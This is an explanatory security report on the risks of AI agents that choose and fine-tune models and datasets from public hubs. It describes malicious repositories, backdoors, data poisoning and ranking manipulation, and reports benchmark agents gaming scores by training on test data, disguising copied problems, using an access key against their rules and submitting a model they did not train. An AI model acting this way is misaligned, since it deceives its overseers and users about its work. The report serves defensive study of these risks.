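# Security risks of AI agents that choose and fine-tune public models

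## Background: model hubs, fine-tuning and what can be compromised

A model hub is a public website that hosts machine-learning models and datasets for download. Most people who need a model for a particular job start from one that a company or a stranger has already trained. They fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on examples of the job, and often publish the result on the same hub, where others may build on it. AI agents can now do this work from a goal as short as "make this model better at medical questions". An agent may pick a file that someone has tampered with, or one that was faulty from the start, and build it into a new model before any person has looked at it.

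### Hugging Face, and who can publish there

The company Hugging Face runs the largest model hub. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) puts it at over 1.5 million models in early 2025, with more than 100,000 added each month. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives about 2.1 million for January 2026. By November 2026, the security specialist Düzgün had gone through 3.27 million public model repositories, according to the Russian-language news report *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026). The increase from January to November works out to roughly 117,000 new models a month, or nearly 4,000 a day. Hugging Face also reports 1.5 million datasets, though a later paragraph on the same page still gives 500,000.

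Anyone with an account can upload a model to Hugging Face without an editor's approval. The Python command `push_to_hub`, documented in Hugging Face's *Model sharing*, creates a repository and uploads the files in one line. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reported that in November 2026 the security firm JFrog found 175 accounts that had posted 3,501 pages in a single day to lure people looking for automation scripts for the game Roblox. The same attackers had created at least 201 model repositories, some of them empty.

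### What a repository holds

Every model or dataset on the hub has a repository, which consists of a web page and a folder of files under version control. Each saved change gets its own identifier, called a hash. Hugging Face explains that users can give this hash to the loading library to download that exact version, which engineers call pinning. Without pinning, the library downloads whatever the owner uploaded last.

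Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized language model from Alibaba's Qwen team, has a fairly ordinary repository. Qwen lists fifteen files in it:

| File | Size | Contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five `.safetensors` files | 16.4 GB together | The weights |
| `model.safetensors.index.json` | 32.9 kB | An index of which weights are in which file |
| `config.json` | 728 bytes | Type of model, number of layers and similar settings |
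| `generation_config.json` | 239 bytes | Default settings for producing text |
| `tokenizer.json`, `vocab.json`, `merges.txt` | 15.9 MB together | Rules for cutting text into tokens, the word pieces a model works with |
| `tokenizer_config.json` | 9.73 kB | Special tokens and the chat template |
| `README.md` | 16.7 kB | The model card |
| `LICENSE`, `.gitattributes` | 12.9 kB together | Licence and storage settings |

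The weights are the numbers that training produced. Qwen reports 8.2 billion of them for the base version of this model, which at two bytes each accounts for the 16.4 GB. No one can tell from reading the weights what the model will do with a given input.

The format of a model's weight files affects security. Many older models come as pickle files. Pickle is Python's general format for saving objects, and a pickle file can contain instructions that Python runs when it opens the file. Safetensors files hold only named arrays of numbers, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* recommends them as the safer choice. However, using a data-only format does not guarantee safety for every kind of model file. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined tools that restore a whole model, including its structure, and are advertised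 as loading it safely. They found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of them in the "safe mode" of the Keras framework, and each one let an attacker run arbitrary code.

A model's weights and configuration need a program to interpret them. The blogger jifengwu2k (2026) points out in *Hugging Face Model Repositories* that the names of the arrays are only conventions until a program does so. For a well-known design, that program is already part of Hugging Face's `transformers` library; loading Qwen3 with a version older than 4.51.0 causes an error. For a new design, the uploader has to supply the program, so some repositories also contain Python files. DeepSeek includes `configuration_deepseek.py` with DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, and the hub tags the model's page `custom_code`. The library runs such files only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, which gives them the same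 access to the machine as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues collected around 45,000 repositories with custom code from five hubs.

A language model continues a text, so a chat template is needed to turn the messages in a conversation into a single text, with markers that show who wrote what. The template can also add standing instructions. Developers write it in a small programming language with conditions and loops. The GGUF format packs weights, tokenizer and template into one file for use on home computers. Splunk's *Trust at Inference Time* describes how the templates in these files can include system prompts, tool instructions and the opening words of a reply. Anyone can open a template and read it, but Pillar Security's *From discovery to large scale validation* argues that people do not yet treat templates as code that needs a security check.

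The model card is the description that the uploader writes for a model's page. According to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, it should include intended uses, training data, test results, and metadata for the hub's search filters. Hugging Face does not require a card, and estimates of how many models have one conflict. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, found cards for 67% of 1.86 million models, whereas Horwitz and colleagues write that over 60% have no documentation. Laufer and colleagues counted cards as short as eleven characters and noted a drift towards automatically generated text, so the estimates may differ partly because the two groups disagree on what counts as a card. Horwitz and colleagues add that fewer than 15% of models report an accuracy figure, and these figures are self-reported.

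A dataset repository is simpler than a model repository. It contains the data files, a `README.md` that serves as the dataset card, and sometimes settings that assign files to training or testing. For language models, the data files are mostly tables of text with one example per row, such as a question in one column and a good answer in the next. The hub has a viewer for browsing rows, and the `datasets` library can load the whole table with one line of code or stream it in pieces if it is too large for the disk. People can therefore use a dataset without reading its rows. Even if they read some, harmful rows can be hard to notice because a dataset may have millions of rows and the harmful ones are also ordinary text.

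Weights, datasets, configurations, templates and loading code all count as artifacts, the general word for anything that a training pipeline downloads from a hub.

### Fine-tuning and derived models

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to bring its output closer to a set of examples. Fine-tuning continues this process from a checkpoint, which is a saved set of weights, using far less data. Qwen trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, while fine-tuning it for medical questions may take only a few thousand examples. The fine-tuned model keeps most of the checkpoint's abilities, which is why people start from one, but it can also keep a hidden fault.

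Fine-tuning takes less computation when it trains only an adapter, a small set of added weights, and leaves the original weights fixed. In LoRA, the usual method, a large weight matrix *W* becomes *W + BA*, where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If *B* is 4,096 by 16 and *A* is 16 by 4,096, together they contain 131,072, less than 1% as many. People can share the adapter as a small file, but it doesn't work without the underlying model.

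Quantizing stores a model's existing weights at lower precision, without further training, so that they fit on smaller machines. Qwen's own 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B, for example, takes 4.37 GB. Pillar Security counted over 180,000 quantized models on Hugging Face in January 2026, about 88% of them in the GGUF format. A merge combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them, so it has more than one parent model.

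Each of these methods produces a derived model, which can have descendants of its own. Laufer and colleagues traced 146 models back to IBM's Granite 3.1. Eighteen of them derive from it directly (five fine-tunes and 13 quantized copies), and the whole tree spans five generations. Among derived models, fine-tunes are downloaded most. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) attributes 21% of downloads to models from supervised fine-tuning and 4% to quantized ones. Models that had gone through two or more rounds of derivation accounted for 7%.

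These family trees depend on what uploaders declare. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models name a parent. When an uploader names a parent without specifying the relation, the hub infers it. The page for hipfire's copy of Qwen3-8B shows 1,966 fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B. The hub appears to have counted hipfire's copy as one of them, although hipfire describes it as a quantized model.

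### From a person choosing to an agent choosing

An ML agent is a language model with tools (a command line, web access, a rented processor) that plans and carries out machine-learning work with little or no human input. Hugging Face supports such agents. Its documentation has a section on command-line tools and "skills" for agents, and its *Model(s) Release Checklist* invites people who use a coding agent to release a model to let the agent handle the upload, the model card and the metadata.

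A developer who picks one new model a month has time to look up who made it and to ask a colleague. An agent with the medical-questions goal might pick a checkpoint, three datasets and an adapter in one run, and run again every day. If one artifact in a thousand were bad (an invented figure), the developer's 12 picks a year would give her a 1 − 0.999¹², or about 1.2%, chance of at least one bad pick. The agent's 1,825 picks would give it a chance of about 84%. This calculation assumes that every pick is independent, which is too simple. An agent with a fixed way of choosing will return to the same few artifacts, which lowers its chance of a bad pick but also makes its next choice easier for an attacker to guess.

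### Four kinds of fault

An artifact can have harmful code in its files, altered weights, poisoned data, or a fault that nobody intended.

Harmful code acts on the computer of the person or agent that loads the artifact or follows its instructions. It can be in a Python file, a pickled weight file or a chat template, since software executes the template's conditions and a reader may act on the text it inserts. In May 2026, HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) exposed a repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model and copied its card almost word for word. Its `loader.py` fetched a program that collected browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, Discord data and screenshots, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). The motive was plainly theft. On a machine that trains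 models, a thief would also gain access to expensive processors and to hub passwords that could be used to publish under the victim's name.

Altering a model's weights changes how the model behaves without compromising the computer it runs on. Typically, the attacker adds a backdoor by training the model to behave normally until it receives a particular input, called the trigger, and then to do something else. For example, a coding assistant could write sound programs unless the user mentions a certain company, in which case it adds a security hole. The backdoor gives the attacker some control over whatever other people build on the model, which might interest a spy or a fraudster who wants to get past a filter. This attack is slower and less certain to benefit the attacker than stealing passwords, because somebody must first deploy the model where the attacker can exploit it.

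In data poisoning, an attacker plants examples in a dataset, which take effect only when someone else trains a model on them. The aim can again be a backdoor, but it can also be a lasting bias towards a product or an opinion, or a worse model for a competitor. The attacker doesn't need processors to train a model, and one dataset can affect models of many different designs.

Any of these three makes an artifact compromised, and the attacker may not be its apparent owner. Siddiq and colleagues describe attackers who upload a doctored copy of a good model as an improved version, hijack a trusted maintainer's account, or tamper with files on their way to the user or in a local cache. Their study concerns code, but all three methods would also work for weights or data.

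The most important unintended fault for an agent is test questions in the training data. A benchmark scores models on a fixed set of questions, so a model that has already seen them will score higher than its ability justifies. An agent that chooses by score will then prefer the faulty model. Other unintended faults are wrong labels in a dataset and careless loading code. Siddiq and colleagues mention passwords left in the files and unsafe start-up routines, which an attacker can exploit later.

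### Flagged is not the same as malicious

Digregorio and colleagues describe how Hugging Face runs the antivirus program ClamAV on every upload, lists the suspicious modules that a pickle file would call, and displays results from two outside scanners, Protect AI and JFrog. An artifact that a scanner flags as unsafe may be an attack or a legitimate model in a risky format.

The two categories can differ greatly in size. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 of them. Four million is more than the number of public models on the hub even in November 2026, so the figure presumably includes several versions of the same model, and dividing 51,700 by it gives no usable rate. The 51,700 figure also counts models with flagged issues, not attacks. Düzgün's search, which used a different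 tool and had narrower aims, found five malicious repositories.

Scanners also miss some malicious models. The heise online report *Hugging Face* describes two models with malicious code that researchers found and Hugging Face had not flagged. ClamAV and Protect AI found no problem, and the hub's pickle scanner apparently did not recognise the file as a pickle. The model the researchers examined looked more like a test of the technique than a working attack.

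All these tools scan mainly for code. That may be one reason why most known attacks on the hub are attempts to run a program on someone's machine, since investigators find the attacks their scanners can detect. On the page for OpenAI community's *gpt2*, individual files are labelled "Safe". The label means that the scanners found nothing suspicious in the file, but a backdoor in the weights would not change it.

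## How an agent chooses and trains a model, step by step

Programs have been choosing models from Hugging Face on their own since at least 2023, when researchers from Microsoft and Zhejiang University published HuggingGPT. It used ChatGPT to split a request into subtasks and assign each one to a Hugging Face model. For each subtask, the system kept only models with the matching tag, ranked them by downloads, and put the descriptions of the top few into ChatGPT's prompt for it to choose from. HuggingGPT ran the chosen model without changing it, while newer agents also train on the artifacts they choose.

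*AutoHF*, a Python package whose current version dates from June 2026, follows a fixed procedure. The user types `autohf train "sentiment analysis"`, and the package identifies the type of task, searches the hub for datasets, ranks them and trains a model. Hugging Face's own ml-intern is less constrained. According to ToolBrain's *huggingface/ml-intern Review (2026)* (2026), it came out in April 2026 and takes requests in plain English. KDnuggets' *Getting Started with Hugging Face ML Intern* describes it as working like a junior engineer, reading documentation, searching GitHub, writing scripts, starting training jobs and checking the results.

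*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how such agents behave. Each agent received a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and had ten hours on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor, to raise the model's score on one benchmark. The agent had open internet access but was given no training data, starter code or settings.

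### The goal

The agent starts from a prompt. In PostTrainBench, the prompt names the base model and the benchmark and sets the goal of getting the highest score possible. The agent chooses the data sources and training methods, and must never ask the user for feedback. The rules forbid training on the test questions, changing the evaluation script and fine-tuning any other model. These rules keep the test fair, but none of them requires the agent to consider who published a dataset or whether it is safe to use.

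Because the prompt fixes the base model, PostTrainBench tests how agents choose data but provides little evidence about how they would choose a checkpoint. Two later projects, *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) and *LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization* (2026), also start from an assigned model. Outside such tests, users often leave the choice at least partly open. For example, a sample command in BestHub's *Open-Source ML Intern* is `ml-intern "fine-tune llama on my dataset"`. Llama is a family of Meta models with many copies and variants on the hub, so the agent has to choose one.

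### Search and shortlist

A selection signal is a visible property that an agent uses to pick one artifact over another. In a plain hub search, the main signal is how well the description fits the request. The search tool in *ParetoRSI-Gym* takes keywords, tags and dataset metadata, and returns candidate datasets with their cards. The agent then picks datasets and decides which subsets or splits (parts the uploader has marked for training or testing) to take. Uploaders wrote almost everything the agent has read by this point.

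According to its description, *AutoHF* ranks datasets by popularity, measured in downloads and likes, and by how complete their metadata is. An uploader can therefore improve a dataset's ranking by filling in more metadata fields. The listed signals do not include the repository's age, the publisher's identity or security scan results. The package also has an option to list top models for a task, which a user can use to pick a checkpoint.

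An agent's choice also depends on how long it searches. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes a system that generates practice tasks for research agents, and each task may need a dataset. The system prompts a language model to select one dataset from the search results, to avoid searching again if they already contain a suitable one, and to make sure that the dataset "plausibly exists on HuggingFace". Under these instructions, the model takes the first suitable dataset it finds, which favors those that the hub's search ranks near the top. The model may also change the research topic slightly to fit the datasets it has found.

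An agent can also find a dataset through a paper, as ml-intern does by following citations to the datasets behind it. *From Intent to Improvement* (2026) includes requests of this kind among its 200 test queries for dataset search on Hugging Face. Some of the queries describe a need that a dataset card can usually answer, while others start from a paper, model or collection and ask for a dataset connected to it. Of the 30 that ask for a neighbour of a known item, 29 take more than one step to answer. An attacker would find it harder to invent a link to something with its own reputation than to invent a good description. However, a citation usually gives a dataset's name, and the agent still has to find the right repository.

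*TrainExplorer* (2026), a system of several cooperating agents, relies most heavily on papers. Its developers collected more than 300 papers on training methods and data, screening them by citation count and the prestige of the journal or conference. The system's choices therefore also depend on popularity, but of papers rather than repositories. Before each run, a planning agent reads an index of titles and short summaries and opens the entries that look relevant.

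Finally, an agent may choose a dataset it learned about in training, since language models are trained on a lot of text about well-known datasets. In PostTrainBench, the agents mostly used established datasets such as MBPP (a set of Python exercises), glaive-function-calling and Hermes. An agent that searches by name doesn't compare candidates, so it would not consider a new repository with a clever description, but it might consider a copy of a well-known dataset under nearly the same name.

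### Download and inspection

Once the agent has a dataset's name and split, it loads the dataset. How much of the data it sees depends on what it chooses to print, perhaps the column names, the number of rows and a few examples.

Agents often look at their data. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *AutoTrainess*, built a set of tools and written procedures for agents that train models, and counted how the agents used them. With the full set, the agents read dataset content 725 times and cleaned a dataset 95 times, but looked for new data sources only 18 times. When the researchers removed the data tools, the agents read data a fifth less often, the share of training commands that failed rose from 7.2% to 12.7%, and the score for one base model, Qwen3-4B, fell from 32.6% to 29.1%.

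Inspecting the data helps by catching faults that stop training or lower the score. Yu and colleagues instruct the agent to filter out garbage text, corrupted examples, duplicates, unrealistic synthetic patterns and possible leaks of test questions. The agent might happen to find poisoned examples while doing this, but it has no particular reason to find them if they are well-formed, varied and on topic, because those are the properties it is checking for.

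### Training, evaluation and retry

Every agent in PostTrainBench relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the answers in a dataset. Rank and colleagues saw reinforcement learning only in agents built on Anthropic's Claude models, and only as a second stage. In reinforcement learning, the model tries a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful answers more likely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used it in 33% of tasks and Claude Opus 4.6 in 3%. The reliance on supervised fine-tuning is a security risk because the model also learns to reproduce any wrong or malicious answers in the dataset.

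After training, the agent tests the model, and from then on the benchmark score decides. *TrainExplorer* puts the whole task in one formula:

s* = arg max E(θₛ)

Here *s* is a training solution (a choice of data and training methods), θₛ is the model it produces, and *E* is that model's score from a fixed evaluator. The agent has time for only a limited number of attempts, so it submits the highest-scoring model it has tested. The formula ranks models only by this score. If a backdoor has no effect on the benchmark's questions, the backdoored model and a clean one can have the same *E*, and the agent then has no reason to prefer the clean one. Leaked test questions in a dataset raise *E*, which makes the agent more likely to choose that dataset.

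Most attempts fail to improve the score. Yu and colleagues found that the agent, given their full set of tools, moved from training to evaluation 111 times and kept seven improvements. Agents usually keep the same data source when they retry, so repeated attempts may not remove a bad dataset. *TrainExplorer* measured how often agents changed either the data source or the training objective between consecutive training runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line agent, did so 9.5% of the time. Otherwise it kept both and adjusted something smaller, such as the learning rate or the formatting. The TrainExplorer system, designed to explore more widely, did so 37.5% of the time.

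Switching datasets does not necessarily remove the effect of earlier data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, each round's model goes into a pool, and the agent picks one model from the pool to start the next round from. An agent could therefore stop using a poisoned dataset after the first round but still build on the model it trained on that dataset.

### Publication

A PostTrainBench run ends when the agent saves its model in a folder called `final_model`. Ml-intern can also upload the finished checkpoint to the hub. It can run without human input, and BestHub gives a one-line command for this that sets a limit of 100 iterations. In a team, it can send approval requests and error messages over Slack. According to ToolBrain, ml-intern uploads a record of every session to a private dataset, where the owner can later read what the agent did.

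Once the agent publishes its model, the model can appear in other agents' search results. The agent may have written the model card, and it will probably include the benchmark score there, since it spent the run improving that score. Another agent searching for a medical model will then see a relevant description and a good score, but no information about the datasets unless the first agent listed them.

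### How good the agents are

The risk depends partly on whether anyone would use an agent for this work, so the scores matter. Rank and colleagues combined four base models (Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Gemma-3-4B) with seven benchmarks, which makes 28 tasks for each agent:

- AIME 2025, with competition mathematics, and GSM8K, with school mathematics
- GPQA, with graduate-level science questions
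- HumanEval, in which the model completes short Python functions
- BFCL, which tests whether a model can write correct calls to software tools
- the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard
- an easier selection from HealthBench, with medical conversations

The overall score is a weighted average. Each benchmark's weight is proportional to 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score is that of the instruction-tuned models, which the developers trained to follow instructions. Benchmarks on which this training raised scores less therefore count for more. AIME has about three times the weight of BFCL.

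The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned models and 7.5% for the untrained base models. Much of this improvement over the base models was possible without training. When Rank and colleagues put a few worked examples in the prompt, the base models reached 18.1%. Base models often fail because they answer in the wrong format, and a little fine-tuning corrects that. On narrow tasks, agents sometimes outperform the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, where Google's own instruction-tuned version gets 67%. The comparison is not quite fair, because Google was training a general-purpose model and the agent was training for a single benchmark, but many people who fine-tune a model also want it for one job.

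Scores have risen since then. The table combines the original results with later ones from Yu and colleagues and *TrainExplorer*.

| System | Language model behind the agent | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base models, untrained | none | 7.5% |
| Base models with worked examples in the prompt | none | 18.1% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
| AutoTrainess | GPT-5.4 | 26.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.8 | 32.9% |
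| ANDES | GLM-4.7 | 33.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2% |
| TrainExplorer | GLM-5.2 | 39.0% |
| Official instruction-tuned models | none | 51.1% |

Small differences in this table mean little. For GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex program, with no additional tools, Rank and colleagues report 20.2%, Yu and colleagues 23.2% and *TrainExplorer* 19.0%. That 4.2-point spread is larger than TrainExplorer's 2.8-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol. TrainExplorer also chooses its final model by comparing scores on the evaluation set, then reports that model's mean score over three more tests on the same set. Repeating the test averages out random variation in the model's answers, but it doesn't remove any advantage the model got from being chosen as the best of many on those same questions.

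In the original tests, the base models stayed at 7.5% when GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the agent. With ANDES, a tool that generates training data on request, GLM-4.7 raised the score to 33.4%. An agent that makes its own data can download less from the hub, but it then depends on the model that writes the examples.

### One run in detail

Rank and colleagues published a condensed record of one run, in which Claude Opus 4.5 trained Gemma-3-4B for HumanEval. The run took 104 turns and 9 hours 20 minutes, and cost $4.62 in language model fees.

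| Turns | Time left | What the agent did | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–11 | 9:59 | Wrote a list of seven tasks, checked the processor, tested the untrained model on 20 questions | 0% |
| 17–26 | not given | Searched the web for "magicoder OSS instruct dataset", wrote a training script with a filter against test questions | Script ready |
| 35–42 | not given | Started two passes over 203,178 examples | Ran out of time at 38%, after 5 h 43 min |
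| 43–54 | 3:57 | Cut the data to 20,000 examples and one pass | Training finished |
| 66–80 | not given | Found that the model would not load without a certain configuration file, downloaded the file from Google's repository | 28.7% on 150 questions |
| 87–104 | 0:48 | Trained for two passes on 30,000 examples, copied the result to the final folder | 37.3% on 150 questions |

The agent's search query already contained the name of a dataset. The published part of the record doesn't show the agent searching the hub for coding data in general and comparing the results. It chose the dataset because it was familiar, and the source looks reasonable, since Magicoder is a well-known project. The number of examples then depended entirely on the time available. When the first attempt timed out, the agent went from 203,178 examples to 20,000 because that was what it could finish.

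The agent downloaded one file in response to an error message. Gemma 3 also handles images, so the evaluation software required a file called `preprocessor_config.json`, which the agent fetched from the official repository. This was the right fix, but it shows that an artifact can enter a run long after the agent has finished choosing its data.

The agent had been given only a general rule against test data, and it wrote the filter on its own initiative. The filter listed more than 70 function names from HumanEval, which has 164 problems, and dropped any training example that defined a function with one of those names. It would still miss copies of problems that weren't on the list, and copies of listed problems whose functions had been renamed.

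The times in the record are not quite consistent. The agent was 9 hours 12 minutes into the run when it had 48 minutes left, and the run took 9 hours 20 minutes in total. That leaves eight minutes for two passes over 30,000 examples and a test, though the first attempt processed about 27,000 examples an hour. One of the times may be misplaced in the condensed version. The discrepancy does not affect what the agent chose.

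Rank and colleagues estimate that renting the processor for ten hours costs $30. At under $35 a run, starting one every day would be cheap.

### Bad choices that needed no attacker

The agents in PostTrainBench picked data they should not have used, even though nobody had planted anything for them to find. Some of these choices look like honest mistakes. In other cases, the agent named the forbidden material in its own notes, which is the best evidence of deliberate cheating available from a program.

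The clearest mistake concerns BFCL, whose dataset on Hugging Face has a split called "train" that contains the evaluation data. GPT-5.1 Codex Max frequently trusted the label and treated the split as training data. In 12 runs on BFCL, three for each of four base models, it did so with three of the base models. Rank and colleagues classify this as reward hacking, their term for raising the score without improving the model, but they also write that the agent failed to recognise what the split contained. For security, such a mistake may be more worrying than deliberate reward hacking, because an agent misled by an accidentally wrong label will presumably also be misled by a deliberately wrong one.

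In a second, harder-to-spot case, Claude Opus 4.6 loaded CodeFeedback-Filtered-Instruction, a general collection of coding questions and answers that includes problems derived from HumanEval. The agent would have had to compare the two datasets to discover this. Any fault that one dataset inherits from another can enter a training run in the same way.

GPT-5.1 Codex Max had permission to use an OpenAI access key only for evaluation. About two and a half hours into one run, it noted that it could not use the key to generate training data and switched to filtered open datasets. At around seven hours, after several failed attempts, it used the key to generate data anyway and did not mention the rule again. Rank and colleagues think the rule had probably dropped out of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. An instruction to use only trusted publishers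 could drop out just as easily.

### Deliberate cheating, and agents that did not cheat

As they added more agents, Rank and colleagues had another language model audit every run. It raised 23 contamination flags across five agents. Claude Opus 4.6, the highest scorer, received 12 of those flags in 84 runs, and eight of the 12 were on HumanEval.

Several agents wrote down what they were doing. MiniMax M2.5 loaded all 448 questions of GPQA, repeated them ten times, and explained in a comment that this was "to overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 labelled part of one script as exact BFCL samples with the correct answers. In another case, it kept HumanEval problems unchanged but added `_custom` to the function names, which Rank and colleagues read as an attempt to hide the copying. The filter Opus 4.5 wrote in the run above would have missed these problems because it looked for the exact names.

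Kimi K2.5 broke a different rule by submitting Qwen's own instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B as its final model after its attempts to fine-tune Qwen3-1.7B-Base had produced only garbage. The substitution is disclosed in the script's description, but someone who downloaded only the weights could not have known that the agent had not trained the model, so the model's recorded lineage would be wrong from the start.

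The count of 23 could be too high or too low. The auditing model had instructions to treat unclear cases as violations, which would produce some false alarms. It also worked from the code of each run, which makes it easy to catch a benchmark loaded by name but hard to catch overlap inside a large general dataset, so the violations it missed may well be the unintentional ones.

The line between legitimate diagnosis and contamination is also unclear. Opus 4.6 studied particular BFCL failures and wrote training data to fix them, which Rank and colleagues count as contamination. Yu and colleagues build a milder form of this into their tools. After each evaluation, the agent gets 15 random test examples with the correct answers, summarizes what went wrong, and uses that summary to plan the next round. Their procedure does include a later check for leaked data.

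There is also considerable evidence that agents tried to follow the rules. All the agents in PostTrainBench mentioned the contamination rule in their notes, most looked for other data, and Opus 4.5 wrote its own filter. One Claude agent noticed that the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B was good at calling tools, but reread the task and concluded that it had to use the base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no violations in any run and still came second, with a score of 21.6%.

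That last result weakens Rank and colleagues' conclusion that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. They cite Opus 4.6, which had the highest score and broke the rules most often. But Gemini 3.1 Pro was only 1.6 points behind, and cheating did not put Opus 4.6 ahead, because flagged runs received the score of the untrained base model. Capability may make sophisticated cheating possible, but the difference in how often these two agents cheated must come from something else, perhaps how their developers trained them.

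Test conditions also seem to affect whether agents cheat. *BAITBENCH* (2026) reports that agents described as unconstrained cheated in four of five preliminary PostTrainBench runs, but five runs are too few to estimate a rate.

*LLM Agents for Automated Post-Training via Structured Recipe Optimization*, a later paper, responds to these findings by barring test questions, and anything derived from them, from every stage of data preparation. Its system trains only from the assigned checkpoint and records a hash of every data source, so an auditor can establish exactly which data went into a run.

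## How rankings and descriptions can be manipulated

An agent that has never used a model or dataset has to judge it by what the hub shows: its age, its download count, how well its description fits the task, and perhaps a benchmark score. These selection signals are useful as long as nobody manipulates them, but an attacker can fake all of them, most of them easily.

### Recency and popularity

It is reasonable to prefer recent models and datasets, since new models are often better than older ones of the same size and a new version of a dataset may fix mistakes in the last one. Recency is also the easiest signal to fake, because an attacker only has to upload something. The attacker can gain more by uploading just after a well-known company's release, when many people are looking for the new model and few know its exact address.

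Popularity is a better guide in principle, because if 100,000 people had downloaded a model that didn't work, some would probably have complained. But users are unlikely to notice a backdoor, and an agent can't tell from a download count alone whether a known organisation made the model. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (Suri, Chaudhari et al., 2025) reports that one individual's quantized copy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had 304,000 downloads in May 2025, almost as many as Microsoft's original with 316,000. The Dolphin model had nearly 1.5 million that month without institutional backing or a peer-reviewed paper. Nothing suggests that the copy or Dolphin is harmful.

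How much fake downloads help depends on the ranking formula. ClawHub is a registry of agent skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that agents download to learn a task. Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026), in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, modelled its search ranking as:

score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

The score uses the logarithm of downloads, so the first few hundred matter most. Going from 0 to 579 downloads, the sample average, adds slightly more to the score than going from 579 to 244,000. An attacker would need to fake only hundreds of downloads to manipulate such a formula.

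Saha and colleagues also tested what happens when skills have no downloads. They altered copies of the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, adding text tuned to rank higher. At launch, the altered versions won 94% of the comparisons. An hour later they won only 40%, presumably because the original skills had gained downloads. Counting downloads therefore protects against a newcomer with a clever description, but it also gives the newcomer a reason to fake downloads.

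### The false Privacy Filter repository

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. The imitation that HiddenLayer exposed on 7 May, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. It had 80% as many downloads in that time as the popular copy of Phi-3.5-mini had in a month.

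HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated, and the evidence is strongest for the likes. Of the 667 accounts that left likes, 504 had names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 had names made of an adjective, a noun and four digits. Some real people choose such names, but it is very unlikely that 657 out of 667 would. HiddenLayer does not explain how the attackers might have produced the downloads. The Hacker News and Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* took their figures from HiddenLayer, so they don't independently confirm them. If most of the downloads were fake, the number of real victims could be very small.

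The cost of this manipulation is hard to estimate. The likes required several hundred accounts, but attackers can evidently get accounts in bulk, since the Roblox spammers of November 2026 used 175 in one day. The cost of a fake download depends on how the hub counts downloads and how well it filters out repeated ones.

The copied model card kept its link to OpenAI's own PDF, but the attackers had changed the instructions so that users would copy the repository to their computer and run a script, `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux and macOS. Downloading the files alone did not trigger the attack. `loader.py` first ran decoy code with fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, so the attackers could change the harmful part without touching the repository. On Windows, the command downloaded a second script that asked for administrator rights, set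 Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore the next download, and started the password stealer.

An ML agent would probably have escaped this attack. If it loaded the weights through the usual library, it would have had no reason to run `loader.py`. The stealer also worked only on Windows (on Linux and macOS the command failed silently), and most rented training machines run Linux. But agents with command-line access follow setup instructions, and a Linux version would not have been much harder to write.

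Some of the suspicious accounts also followed the account `anthfu`. On 24 April, it had uploaded six repositories with a nearly identical loader. They were named after models that people were likely to be searching for, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a Qwen3.6 model supposedly distilled from Claude 4.6 Opus, and five of the six names contained "gguf". These repositories imitated the kind of derived model that a person or agent might pick for a small project, so they are more relevant to model choice than the false Privacy Filter. HiddenLayer does not report download counts for them.

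The attackers may have had experience with other software registries. One of their servers also distributed a program that contacted a domain known from a malicious package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. HiddenLayer calls the two campaigns "possibly linked". That caution seems right, because different criminals can share a server.

The fake Privacy Filter was new, apparently popular and well described, and copying OpenAI's model card would have copied any test results on it. But the attackers could not copy the owner's name. The genuine repository is `openai/privacy-filter`, so an agent that checked the part before the slash would have rejected the fake.

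### Descriptions written to be chosen

An agent can't test thousands of models, but it can read a paragraph about each of ten, so choosing by description makes sense. An attacker can use a language model to write a good description in minutes. The description may even be true, because a poisoned dataset described as containing medical questions can in fact contain them.

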